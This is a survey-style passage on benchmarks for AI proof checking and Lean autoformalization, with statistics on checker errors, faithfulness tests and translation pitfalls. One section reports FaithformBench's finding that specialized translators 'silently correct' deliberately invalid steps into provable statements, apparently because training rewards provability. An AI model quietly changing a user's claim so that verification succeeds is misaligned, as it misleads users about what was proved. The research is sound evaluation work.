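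A proof assistant can make both checks if the step is in a formal language. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from written solutions to 3,015 exercises in Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*. A language model first rewrote each solution in a structured language that kept its steps. A program then turned each step into one or more small theorems, or "gaps", each with the assumptions available at that point and the statement to derive from them. This gave 26,116 gaps, with a median of seven per exercise. Another model translated them into Lean, and people settled the cases that reviewing models had flagged.

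Earlier steps count as proved. In the running example, the gap for line 1 would have "A is compact" and "B is compact" among its assumptions and "A × B is compact" as its goal. The gap for line 3 would have lines 1 and 2 among its assumptions.

For a smaller comparison, Xie and colleagues took one gap from each of 280 exercises and gave each model eight attempts at every gap and every whole exercise.

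| Model | Gaps solved | Whole exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |

Part of the drop comes from having to get every step right. A model that solves 88% of single steps would get through nine independent steps only 32% of the time (0.88⁹). On a whole exercise, the model also has to find the steps and fit the full proof into the same 8,192 tokens it gets for a single gap, so the low scores in the last column partly reflect the length limit.

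Every gap in ProofGap has a Lean proof, so the test can't show whether a model would notice a wrong step. If a model failed to prove a step from a user's own draft, the step might be false, the translation into Lean might be bad, or the proof might be too hard for the model.

### Omission or gap?

Line 1 of the proof does not prove that a product of compact sets is compact. This omission is acceptable in a research paper but is a gap in a topology course that has just set this fact as homework. An omission is acceptable if the intended reader can supply the missing argument without much trouble and without changing the claim.

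*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, uses a severity scale for errors in research papers. An error is minor if a short, routine repair fixes it without weakening any substantive claim. It is moderate if the repair requires a real argument or a limited weakening of the claims. It is serious if the repair requires an essentially new proof or a major loss to the paper's claims, or if no repair is known. A one-symbol error can fall anywhere on the scale, and it counts as a typo only if a reader with the expected background can infer the correction uniquely and no argument has to change.

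Specialists also leave out hypotheses that everyone in their field takes for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a test in which an AI checker rejected a proof about a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group because the proof treated the subgroup as linear, meaning a group of matrices. The general definition doesn't require this, but people in that area assume it. The checker also rejected two proofs that divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. The definition allows those entries to be zero, although they are positive in typical applications. Experts had passed all three proofs. A newcomer to the field might still find the objections useful, since each identifies a hypothesis that the text leaves out.

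### What the figures mean to a user

Suppose a checker reads 100 proofs, 20 of which are wrong. It flags 16 of the wrong proofs and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The table also shows what the same checker would do if 50 of the 100 proofs were wrong.

| Figure | 20 wrong | 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught: share of wrong proofs that it flags | 16/20 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate: share of sound proofs that it flags | 8/80 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
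| Share of its alarms that are false | 8/24 = 33% | 5/45 = 11% |
| Share of passed proofs that are wrong | 4/76 = 5% | 10/55 = 18% |

The first two figures describe the checker and are the ones to use when comparing checkers. The other two matter more to someone interpreting a verdict. An author whose proof is flagged should read the objection before rewriting anything, because one flag in three is false. For someone who wants to build on a theorem, a pass lowers the probability of an error in the proof from 20% to about 5%. As with the judges in QEDBench, a pass is less reassuring when more of the proofs contain errors.

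An evaluation needs a separate figure for how often the checker locates the error. If the checker flags 16 of 20 wrong proofs and names the right line in 12 of those 16, it has caught and located 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%.

Plain accuracy can mislead when most proofs are sound, as it would have in CounterMath, where most statements are true. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong proofs flagged and the share of sound proofs passed. The checker above scores (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%, and one that passes everything scores 50%. Some papers instead use the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is 0 for a checker that passes everything.

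The meaning of "positive" also differs between papers. A false positive can be a sound proof that the checker flags or a wrong one that it passes, so the results below are all restated as errors caught and false alarms.

### Provers as checkers

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models on writing proofs and on checking them. The proof-writing set has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. For checking, experts annotated 888 proofs written by language models.

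The annotators read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because the first one is often trivial. They separated recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation, from fatal ones that break the argument. If a test required only the first error, a checker could earn full marks for finding a misprint in step 2 and still miss a false lemma in step 9.

A checker had to give a verdict and explain it. GPT-OSS-120B then compared the verdict and explanation with the experts' annotations. Its assessments agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, although it was a poor checker itself.

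| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Exam problems proved | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 48.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
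| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. An author who finds that the objection is unfounded may wrongly conclude that the proof is fine.

In 94 of the 95 wrongly rejected proofs analysed, GPT-5.5 had been too strict, treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom rejected a sound proof, but it accepted most of the flawed ones, even though it was the second-best prover in the table.

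On the 31 exam problems that appear in both parts of the test, models that were better at proving tended to catch more errors (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models) but also to reject more sound proofs (0.49). Proving ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a model balances catching errors against accepting sound proofs.

All these rates are probably worse than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which repeated runs of a smaller model disagreed and dropped the ones that were easy to judge.

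The proving scores also come from an automatic checker, which the researchers trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. On 94 proofs held out from training, it passed 79.4% of the sound ones and 15% of the flawed ones. If those rates held for GPT-5.5's undergraduate proofs, 64.5% of which passed, about 77% would be sound (0.794 × 0.77 + 0.15 × 0.23 ≈ 0.645). But the rates can't hold everywhere, because a checker that passed 15% of all flawed proofs could hardly have given GPT-OSS-120B a score of 2.2% on the exam problems. The scores are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how many proofs were right.

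### Prompts and repeated runs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models can check competition proofs almost as well as large ones. The study ran six models on three collections of human-graded, olympiad-level proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models trailed further in consistency, more often giving different verdicts on the same proof in three identical runs.

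The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Telling GPT-5.2 to check every step strictly lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it rejected many valid proofs.

Naik and colleagues also read the cases in which GPT-OSS-120B had passed a flawed proof. Sometimes the model repeated the bad reasoning and approved it. In other cases it supplied a missing justification and passed the proof as though the justification had been there. Supplying missing steps is useful for completing a proof, but it makes a checker overlook gaps. If line 1 were removed from the running example, such a checker would supply the fact that products of compact sets are compact and pass the proof.

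One of their prompts uses this by telling the model to repair the proof first, and to reject the proof if the repair took more than trivial work. The final system makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and passes a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of proofs on which three runs agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%.

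A simpler rule is to run one checker several times and reject the proof if any run reports an error. Real runs are far from independent, so repeating them changes the results less than it otherwise would. When Kong and colleagues went from one pass of their trained checker to eight, the share of errors caught rose only from 77% to 85%, and false alarms rose from 18.6% to 20.6%. By comparison, eight independent runs of a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound proofs would catch nearly every error, but would also reject 57% of sound proofs (1 − 0.9⁸).

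Any checker can catch more errors by objecting more often, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports such a comparison for OSVerify, a system Liu collaborates on. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is unreal, minor or substantial. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each method caught with at most 5% false alarms. All methods used GPT-OSS-120B.

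| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify (olympiad-level) | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judges | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A score of 0% means that the judge could meet the limit only by passing every proof. The gains are large, but the First Proof set contains only 35 sound proofs, so the limit allows just one false alarm. One borderline proof could therefore change every score in the column.

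### Checking one step at a time

Long proofs are hard to check partly because a step may depend on something many pages back. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as separate modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results cited in it are correct. Finally, the model combines the objections into a verdict, following a description of how strict the user wants it to be.

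An early result in one olympiad solution was that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as though it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. The mismatch was easy to see once the earlier result was written out as a premise next to the lemma.

The rewriting can also hide an error. A model translating the altered proof about A + B might write "onto" where the author wrote "into", and the check would then approve a different proof from the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues added an optional loop in which the model compares its version with the original and corrects any differences.

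On Hard2Verify, which contains 200 model-written proofs, eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the wrong steps. An ordinary judge caught about as many but flagged more sound steps. The modules helped more on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 solutions from First Proof's second round on which all the referees had agreed, with 24 errors in total. One run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary judge, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, about three quarters of the objections matched an error the referees had named. Only three of the 16 solutions were sound, so the test can't establish how often the method would reject a good proof.

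Sun's checker also makes the model write out each step in more detail and list which facts come from the proof and which from outside. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, the checker rejects the proof, even if it has found no definite error.

The test used 21 First Proof solutions, 11 sound and 10 flawed. To get credit for a flawed one, a checker had to identify a faulty step. Sun's checker rejected all ten flawed solutions and accepted eight of the sound ones. The same model, reading sentence by sentence without the special rules, judged nine of each correctly. Each checker made three mistakes, so the test only weakly supports Sun's conclusion that the rules are indispensable. Sun's checker is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a false theorem.

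Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when the prompt simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects Gemini's training included public discussions of the First Proof problems. The wording may also have helped, since prompts made such a difference in Naik and colleagues' experiments.

### Planted and natural errors

Testers can get flawed papers by planting errors or by collecting papers with errors their authors made. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs in which the error undermines a key claim. With a planted error, the tester knows exactly where it is and what is wrong. But the error may clash with passages that still assume the original text, so a model could find it by looking for inconsistencies instead of following the mathematics. Natural errors were at least plausible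 enough for the papers' own authors to miss them.

*K2-Horizon* similarly objects that planted errors can be of a kind that would not arise in practice. Its own test, MathErrataBench, starts from corrections that authors made in later versions of their preprints. It has 717 issues in 200 papers, mostly in numerical analysis. The model receives the whole paper and must list the issues with their location, severity and an explanation. Almost a third of the issues (224) are overclaims, statements that go beyond what the paper shows. A Lean proof of the theorems wouldn't reveal an overclaim in the introduction.

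Barkallah and colleagues built a similar set of 109 errors in 100 papers from authors' comments on revised papers, such as a note that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that the main result may be false. Even after eight runs, their method and the ordinary judge both missed roughly 40% of the errors. The same small model had missed only about 10% on Hard2Verify, but those proofs are much shorter, so the gap doesn't show how much harder natural errors are to find. A tester could measure that by planting errors in the corrected versions of the same papers and running one checker on both the planted and the natural errors.

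Labels for natural errors are incomplete, since authors correct only the errors they notice and may not mention every correction. An objection that matches no label may have found a new error, so the false-alarm figures from such papers are upper limits. A match isn't conclusive either, because the labels of Barkallah and colleagues give only the error's location, and a checker that objects to the right place for a bad reason still gets credit.

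Experts can read the unmatched objections and judge whether they are correct. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints released by OpenAI, and that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a number theory draft on the Manin constant after 12 rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models had found none. These cases show that the system can find errors that other checks miss, but an author deciding whether to use it would also need to know how many of its objections were unfounded.

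Writing up the results of a check can introduce new mistakes. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers with Lean and several language-model agents. The agent that wrote the final reports made errors in every run. In one draft, it advised the authors to add an argument for a "well known" fact, although none of the reviewing agents had suggested this. A separate agent compares each report with the records and corrects such claims before the authors see them. The system can also recheck a revised paper. When one paper's authors corrected a false lemma, the system repeated only the work on that lemma, which took 17 minutes and cost $5.06.

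## Translating between ordinary and formal mathematics

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the theorem in Lean's language. A user may ask an assistant to translate a statement, a definition or a whole proof, or to turn Lean code back into ordinary mathematical text. Here is the theorem about A + B in Lean, with a proof:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Pointwise

theorem sum_compact {𝕜 X : Type*} [RCLike 𝕜]
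    [AddCommGroup X] [Module 𝕜 X] [TopologicalSpace X]
    [ContinuousAdd X] [ContinuousSMul 𝕜 X]
    {A B : Set X} (hA : IsCompact A) (hB : IsCompact B) :
    IsCompact (A + B) :=
  hA.add hB
```

The second line makes A + B mean the set of all sums. The square brackets hold assumptions about the space. `RCLike 𝕜` makes the scalars real or complex, the next three make X a vector space over them with a topology, and the last two make addition and scaling continuous. The last line proves the theorem by citing Mathlib's version of it.

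Suppose a translator leaves out `[ContinuousAdd X]` and writes `sorry` for the proof. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, but it is now false. One counterexample is the plane with the topology in which a set is open if it meets every line through the origin in an open subset of that line. Scaling is continuous in this topology, but addition is not. The horizontal and vertical segments from −1 to 1 are still compact, because each lies on a single line through the origin. Their sum is the full square, which is not compact because choosing one nonzero point of the square on each line through the origin gives an infinite set with no limit point. ChatGPT's counterexample from 2023 would have been correct with this topology.

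Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover this mistake. A mistranslation that happens to be a true statement is more dangerous. If the translator writes `A ∪ B` for the sum, the proof `hA.union hB` works, and Lean reports no error.

### What the checked proofs of October 2026 prove

If a formal statement doesn't match the ordinary one, a checked proof of it is a correct proof of a different theorem. In OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, for example, the formal statement must express that some algorithm solves 3-SAT fast enough, so it depends on a definition of running time. If that definition let an algorithm look up the answer in a single step, the statement would be easy to prove and irrelevant to real computation, but the kernel would still accept the proof. The refutation stands only because its definitions correctly capture the intended concepts.

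About 156 of the results in OpenAI's release of 6 October came with complete Lean proofs. Readers can skip those proofs, but they still have to read the formal statements and the definitions behind them. It helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement first, as in Formal Conjectures. According to Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, mathematicians also supplied the Lean statements of the targets when Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took eleven days and six billion tokens of output.

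### Compile rate

The simplest measure of a translator is its compile rate, the share of its outputs that Lean accepts as well formed. By this measure, both the false version without continuous addition and the theorem about unions would count as successes.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how much compilation rates overstate faithfulness, using 227 statements from four university textbooks that have no official Lean versions. A translation passed if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The paper's own agent, GPT-5.2 with search and feedback from Lean, compiled 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Three people then read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness check, and by majority vote judged 54 of them wrong.

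One of the 54 claims that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation follows the text almost word for word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies the assumptions but doesn't contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 points, Gemini gave it 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

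Feedback from Lean made such errors more common. A model that edits its code until it compiles can easily change the meaning too. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

### Comparison with a reference

If a trusted Lean version of the statement exists, a program can try to prove that it and the translation imply each other. Two tests from 2025, BEq and BEq+, do this with a deliberately limited proof search.

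To test whether P implies Q, BEq adds P to the file as a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, then looks for a proof of Q that uses P. It first tries a Lean command that searches for a single fact that proves Q. If that fails, a language model writes a proof using only eleven permitted tactics. BEq then does the same in the other direction, and the two statements count as equivalent only if both searches succeed. BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so its results are repeatable and it runs on an ordinary processor.

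Both tests reject many correct translations, because the limited search often fails. Zhang and colleagues applied BEq to 183 pairs of translations that had passed their criterion, each pair translating the same sentence. It certified all 46 pairs that used the same encoding, but only 67 of the other 137. Both tests also accept translations that repeat a mistake in the reference.

### Why logical equivalence is too weak

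The theorem about sums and the theorem about unions are both in Mathlib. One can therefore prove that the first implies the second by assuming the first, ignoring it and citing the second. The converse can be proved the same way, so the two theorems are logically equivalent, as are any two statements provable from Mathlib.

BEq and BEq+ avoid many such cases only because their search is weak, so a better prover would make the test worse. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) showed this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs of statements with different meanings. With no restriction on method, it succeeded for 45 pairs. Even BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to test for this error, including all 18 in which one statement had an extra claim that is easy to prove.

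SemantEq, which appeared in October 2026, changes the question from whether a proof exists to which steps it takes. It allows four kinds:

- *Logical rearrangement*, such as swapping the assumptions about A and B.
- *Rewriting* with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library. Mathlib has an equation that identifies A + B with the image of A × B under addition, so either expression can replace the other.
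- *Change of variables*, such as setting B equal to A, or adding a variable that the statement doesn't use.
- *Structural weakening*, such as adding an assumption or dropping part of the conclusion.

Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. Chains in both directions are necessary because the last two kinds of step can lose information. For example, a chain leads from the theorem about A + B to its special case A + A, but none leads back.

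The steps aren't supposed to bring in new theorems, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this. A rewriting rule can have conditions that the library has to prove, and Li and colleagues concede that such a rule could connect any two provable statements. Their programs therefore also inspect the proof term that the kernel checks. One audit repeats each step without the first statement and rejects the proof if the step still works.

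The first program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for the chains without a language model. The second, SemantEq-ProofAudit, can check proofs from any source, and here it checked proofs from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | Equivalent pairs accepted, out of 407 | Non-equivalent pairs accepted, out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 2 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 266 | 0 |
| SemantEq-ProofAudit, best prompt | 330 | 0 |

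The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Nearly all of the 104 pairs were labelled "equivalent" until Li and colleagues reviewed them, mostly because neither program had accepted them. People made the final decisions, so the new labels may well be right, but a pair that the programs wrongly accepted would have been much less likely to reach this column. Better evidence for SemantEq-Eval comes from ProofNetVerif, a set of pairs that people had judged. Under the original labels, SemantEq-Eval accepted none of 832 unfaithful translations, while BEq+ accepted eight. That comparison did not test the audit of model-written proofs.

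The audit still missed 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs. A rejection means only that the program found no acceptable proof.

### Testing a translation by its consequences

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reference with several smaller theorems, called shadows. Suppose the intended theorem is that if A and B are compact, so are A + B and the set of all differences a − b. One shadow would state the result for sums and the other for differences. A translation passes if it implies each shadow and the shadows together imply the translation. The benchmark contains 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, and the system must supply a complete proof as well as a statement.

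The best system was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent. Its outputs compiled for 61.8% of the problems and passed for 11.2%. Of the 110 outputs that compiled, 20 passed, another 20 followed from the intended theorem but did not fully imply it, and five implied all the shadows but did not follow from them. For the other 65, neither check succeeded.

For six other configurations, two experts judged the outputs that compiled, which made it possible to compare the measures. Precision is the share of the outputs accepted by a measure that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of the outputs accepted by the experts that the measure also accepted.

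| Measure | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 17.8% | 100% | 17.8% |
| Vote of three LLM judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 78.5% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 80.6% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

The agreement figures for the LLM judges and BEq+ are worse than they seem. The experts rejected about 82% of these outputs, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them more often than either did. BEq+ did badly partly because it compares only the final theorem, while these problems often need several supporting definitions.

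A pass on ShadowBench establishes only logical equivalence, and some checks succeed because Mathlib already contains the shadow. An unrelated true theorem could therefore pass in principle, though the experts found no such case.

Han and colleagues also tried their method on ProofNet, a 2023 set of undergraduate exercises that became a standard test for translators. They excluded 31% of its problems because the references were known to be faulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 95.3% of the rest, and across 16 models the pass rate averaged only 2.1 points below the compile rate, so ProofNet can no longer distinguish good translators from each other.

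### LLM judges

Without a reference formalization, testers usually ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the text. The two-judge criterion of Zhang and colleagues agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs randomly sampled from another system. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. They also disagreed with each other about faithfulness, with pairs of reviewers giving the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases.

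As with proof checkers, a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken when errors are rare. If a judge misjudges 10% of correct translations and 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. Something like this seems to have happened with newer models. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the 227 statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. When newer models reviewed the 54 compiled translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they found a translation error in only four.

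Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review and so judged some of its own work. The review had also missed about one error in six in a trial on human-labelled cases. But GPT-5.2 was clearly inconsistent, giving 10 points to one translation and 2 points to a nearly identical one. Nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rates of the two newer models are unknown.

Judges also do worse on advanced material. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 translations of graduate-level statements and definitions. The larger version of CriticLean, a model trained to judge translations, was right 83% and 86% of the time on two older, easier sets, but on the new set it was right for 80% of definitions and 75% of statements. The smaller version was right for only 56% of statements, which is close to guessing.

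### Back-translation and planted errors

Another method is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary text and compare the result with the original. This makes the comparison easier, but the back-translation can hide the error. Given the code without `[ContinuousAdd X]`, a model may well write "let X be a topological vector space", because that is what such code usually means, and the two texts then match despite the missing assumption.

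*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares back-translation with other methods on statements in which a program had planted errors, such as two swapped quantifiers or a dropped assumption. One example is the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set has a maximum. The correct statement is that there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y. Swapping the quantifiers gives the statement that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y, so trying to prove it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

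| Method | Planted errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4% | 2% |
| Can a program prove it? | 41.2% | 3% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 3% |
| LLM judge | 63.3% | 3% |
| Probes | 89.6% | 3% |

The last row is the paper's own method. A model writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the original text, and Lean tests which of them follow from the translation. It is hard to see how this would catch the trivial translation in the example. If the original theorem is provable from Mathlib, so are its consequences, and these then follow from any translation, including the trivial one. The method can catch such an error only when its prover fails to prove some of these consequences within the 30 seconds allowed for each probe. The paper is also inconsistent about the 41.2% figure, which its abstract attributes to the compile test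 and its results attribute to provability, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

### Matching phrase by phrase

A user who is told only that a formalization is "unfaithful" doesn't know what to fix. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes FaithAlign, a dataset in which experts linked each phrase of a text to the part of the Lean code that expresses it and marked each link as faithful or not. In the running example, "topological vector space" would link to the bracketed assumptions. If the code omitted continuity of addition, that requirement would be linked to nothing, and the link would be marked unfaithful. The dataset has 460 items with 4,982 links, of which 750 are unfaithful. About a quarter of the links involve the surrounding text or unstated conventions.

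One item is a faulty reference formalization from ProofNet. In the source textbook, F stands for the real or the complex numbers, as the author explains in an earlier chapter, but the Lean version covers only the complex numbers. Nobody could find this error from the exercise alone, because it doesn't mention the scalars.

The models had to produce the links themselves. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. It nearly always recognized that something was wrong, and its overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty items, and in 4.5% of those with more than one. When an item had exactly two defects, it usually found one. A user who fixed only the defects it reported would often still have a wrong statement. Most missed defects were ones the models had not linked to anything, rather than ones they had examined and misjudged.

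Some translations can't be judged faithful or unfaithful without context. The theorem about A + B, for example, refers to "a vector space" without specifying the scalars, so whether a translation for real scalars alone is faithful depends on which scalars the book assumes. Feng and colleagues removed the context from 146 items, which left 85 without a definite answer. GPT-6 Astra recognized that there was no definite answer in 28.2% of these. When the context was restored in two ways, one making the translation faithful and the other making it unfaithful, the model judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. It can evidently apply a convention it is given, but it tends to assume one instead of asking when none is stated.

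### False input

Users also translate statements to find out whether they are true, so a faithful translation of a false claim must also be false. Suppose someone asks for a Lean version of "if A and B are closed, so is A + B", which is false. If the translator changes one "closed" to "compact", the statement becomes true, and a successful proof would convince the user that the original claim is true.

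In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to school and competition problems and had a language model change each one slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each result. If the prover proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had changed the meaning, which the researchers call silent correction.

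In one example, the input assumes 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers changed a number in the conclusion from 45 to 51. The translator Kimina made x a real number in the original but a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, and Lean accepts a proof.

All four specialized translators often corrected their input in this way. On the harder problems, Goedel, the best of the four on valid steps, did it more often than the other three. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards translators for producing statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

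FaithformBench needs no reference translations, and a weak prover can only make it miss errors, not overcount them. About 2% of the altered steps may still have been valid, which is too few to change the results. The test can show that a translator is unfaithful, but it can't show that one is faithful, because a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

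### Definitions

A wrong definition is harder to catch than a wrong theorem, because a definition needs no proof. Lean would accept a definition of "compact" as "closed and bounded" in any normed space. This is correct in the plane but not in ℓ², where the closed unit ball meets the definition without being compact. Every theorem that uses the definition would inherit the error, and Lean would still accept valid proofs of those theorems.

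Most tests cover only theorem statements. MathAtlas, the collection behind the 200 labelled translations, also includes about 10,000 definitions among its 52,000 extracts from 103 graduate textbooks. It records which earlier definitions each extract depends on. These chains of dependencies average about 30 levels, and many of the concepts in them are missing from Mathlib, so a translator may have to define them first.

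Patel and colleagues scored a translation as correct if it compiled and CriticLean classified it as faithful. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score on definitions, 16.7%, and ReForm, a small specialized model, had the highest on statements, 9.8%. On about 700 extracts with the longest chains, the best model got 2.6% right. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the text just before a definition lowered its score from 16.7% to 15.2%, although definitions often depend on that text.

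These scores are rough, since CriticLean misjudges a fifth of definitions and a quarter of statements. They are also a poor guide to current assistants, because the researchers tested no frontier model as a translator and GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025. Newer models may still be weak at definitions, however. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review of a Claude formalization from 2026 that found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at choosing definitions.

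### Whole proofs

Jana and colleagues list four requirements for translating a theorem and its proof. Lean must accept the code. The proof must be complete, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The formal theorem must mean the same as the original, and the formal proof must follow the original argument. Lean can check the first two requirements, using the command that lists a theorem's axioms for the second. The last two need a judge.

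The test set, the validation part of LoCoBench, has 771 theorems with long proofs. Most come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the rest from a textbook on bounded arithmetic. None had a public Lean version to copy. For each Mizar theorem, two language models each made two comparisons: the Lean statement with the Mizar original, and a back-translation with the text. All four comparisons had to succeed. The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of four attempts met the requirement.

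| System | Compiles | Right theorem with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| The same, with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| The same, with AIProver instead | 100% | 79.8% |

AIProver combines an open-weight model with software for working in Lean, and Jana and colleagues trained the two together. Its advantage over Numina-Lean-Agent comes from algebra and number theory. In logic and related fields, which make up more than half the set, the two systems are practically tied at 70.7% and 70.1%.

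Jana and colleagues did not score the fourth requirement because they know of no reliable way to check it. The requirement matters because a line like `hA.add hB` can be a complete proof of the right theorem without translating the three-line proof through A × B. Suppose a user's version of that proof contains an error, such as "into" for "onto" in line 2. The assistant could translate the theorem correctly, cite Mathlib and report that Lean accepts the formal proof. Lean would then have verified the theorem without checking any of the user's argument.

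Someone who wants their own proof checked needs a translation that keeps its steps, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. ProofGap comes closer to meeting this need because it sets the steps before any model proves them. In training AIProver, Jana and colleagues used length as a crude substitute for comparing steps. They slightly reduced the reward for a Lean proof much shorter or longer than the reference Lean proof, which doesn't penalize a different argument of similar length.

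### From Lean to ordinary text

Informalization seems to have no benchmark of its own, although several of the tests above depend on it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the texts in LoCoBench from formal code and revised each one until a judge model accepted it. When Han and colleagues had only the Lean version of a problem, a language model drafted the text and mathematicians reviewed the problem. Jana and colleagues justify the practice by saying models are far better at informalization than at formalization, but the papers they cite are from 2022 and 2023.

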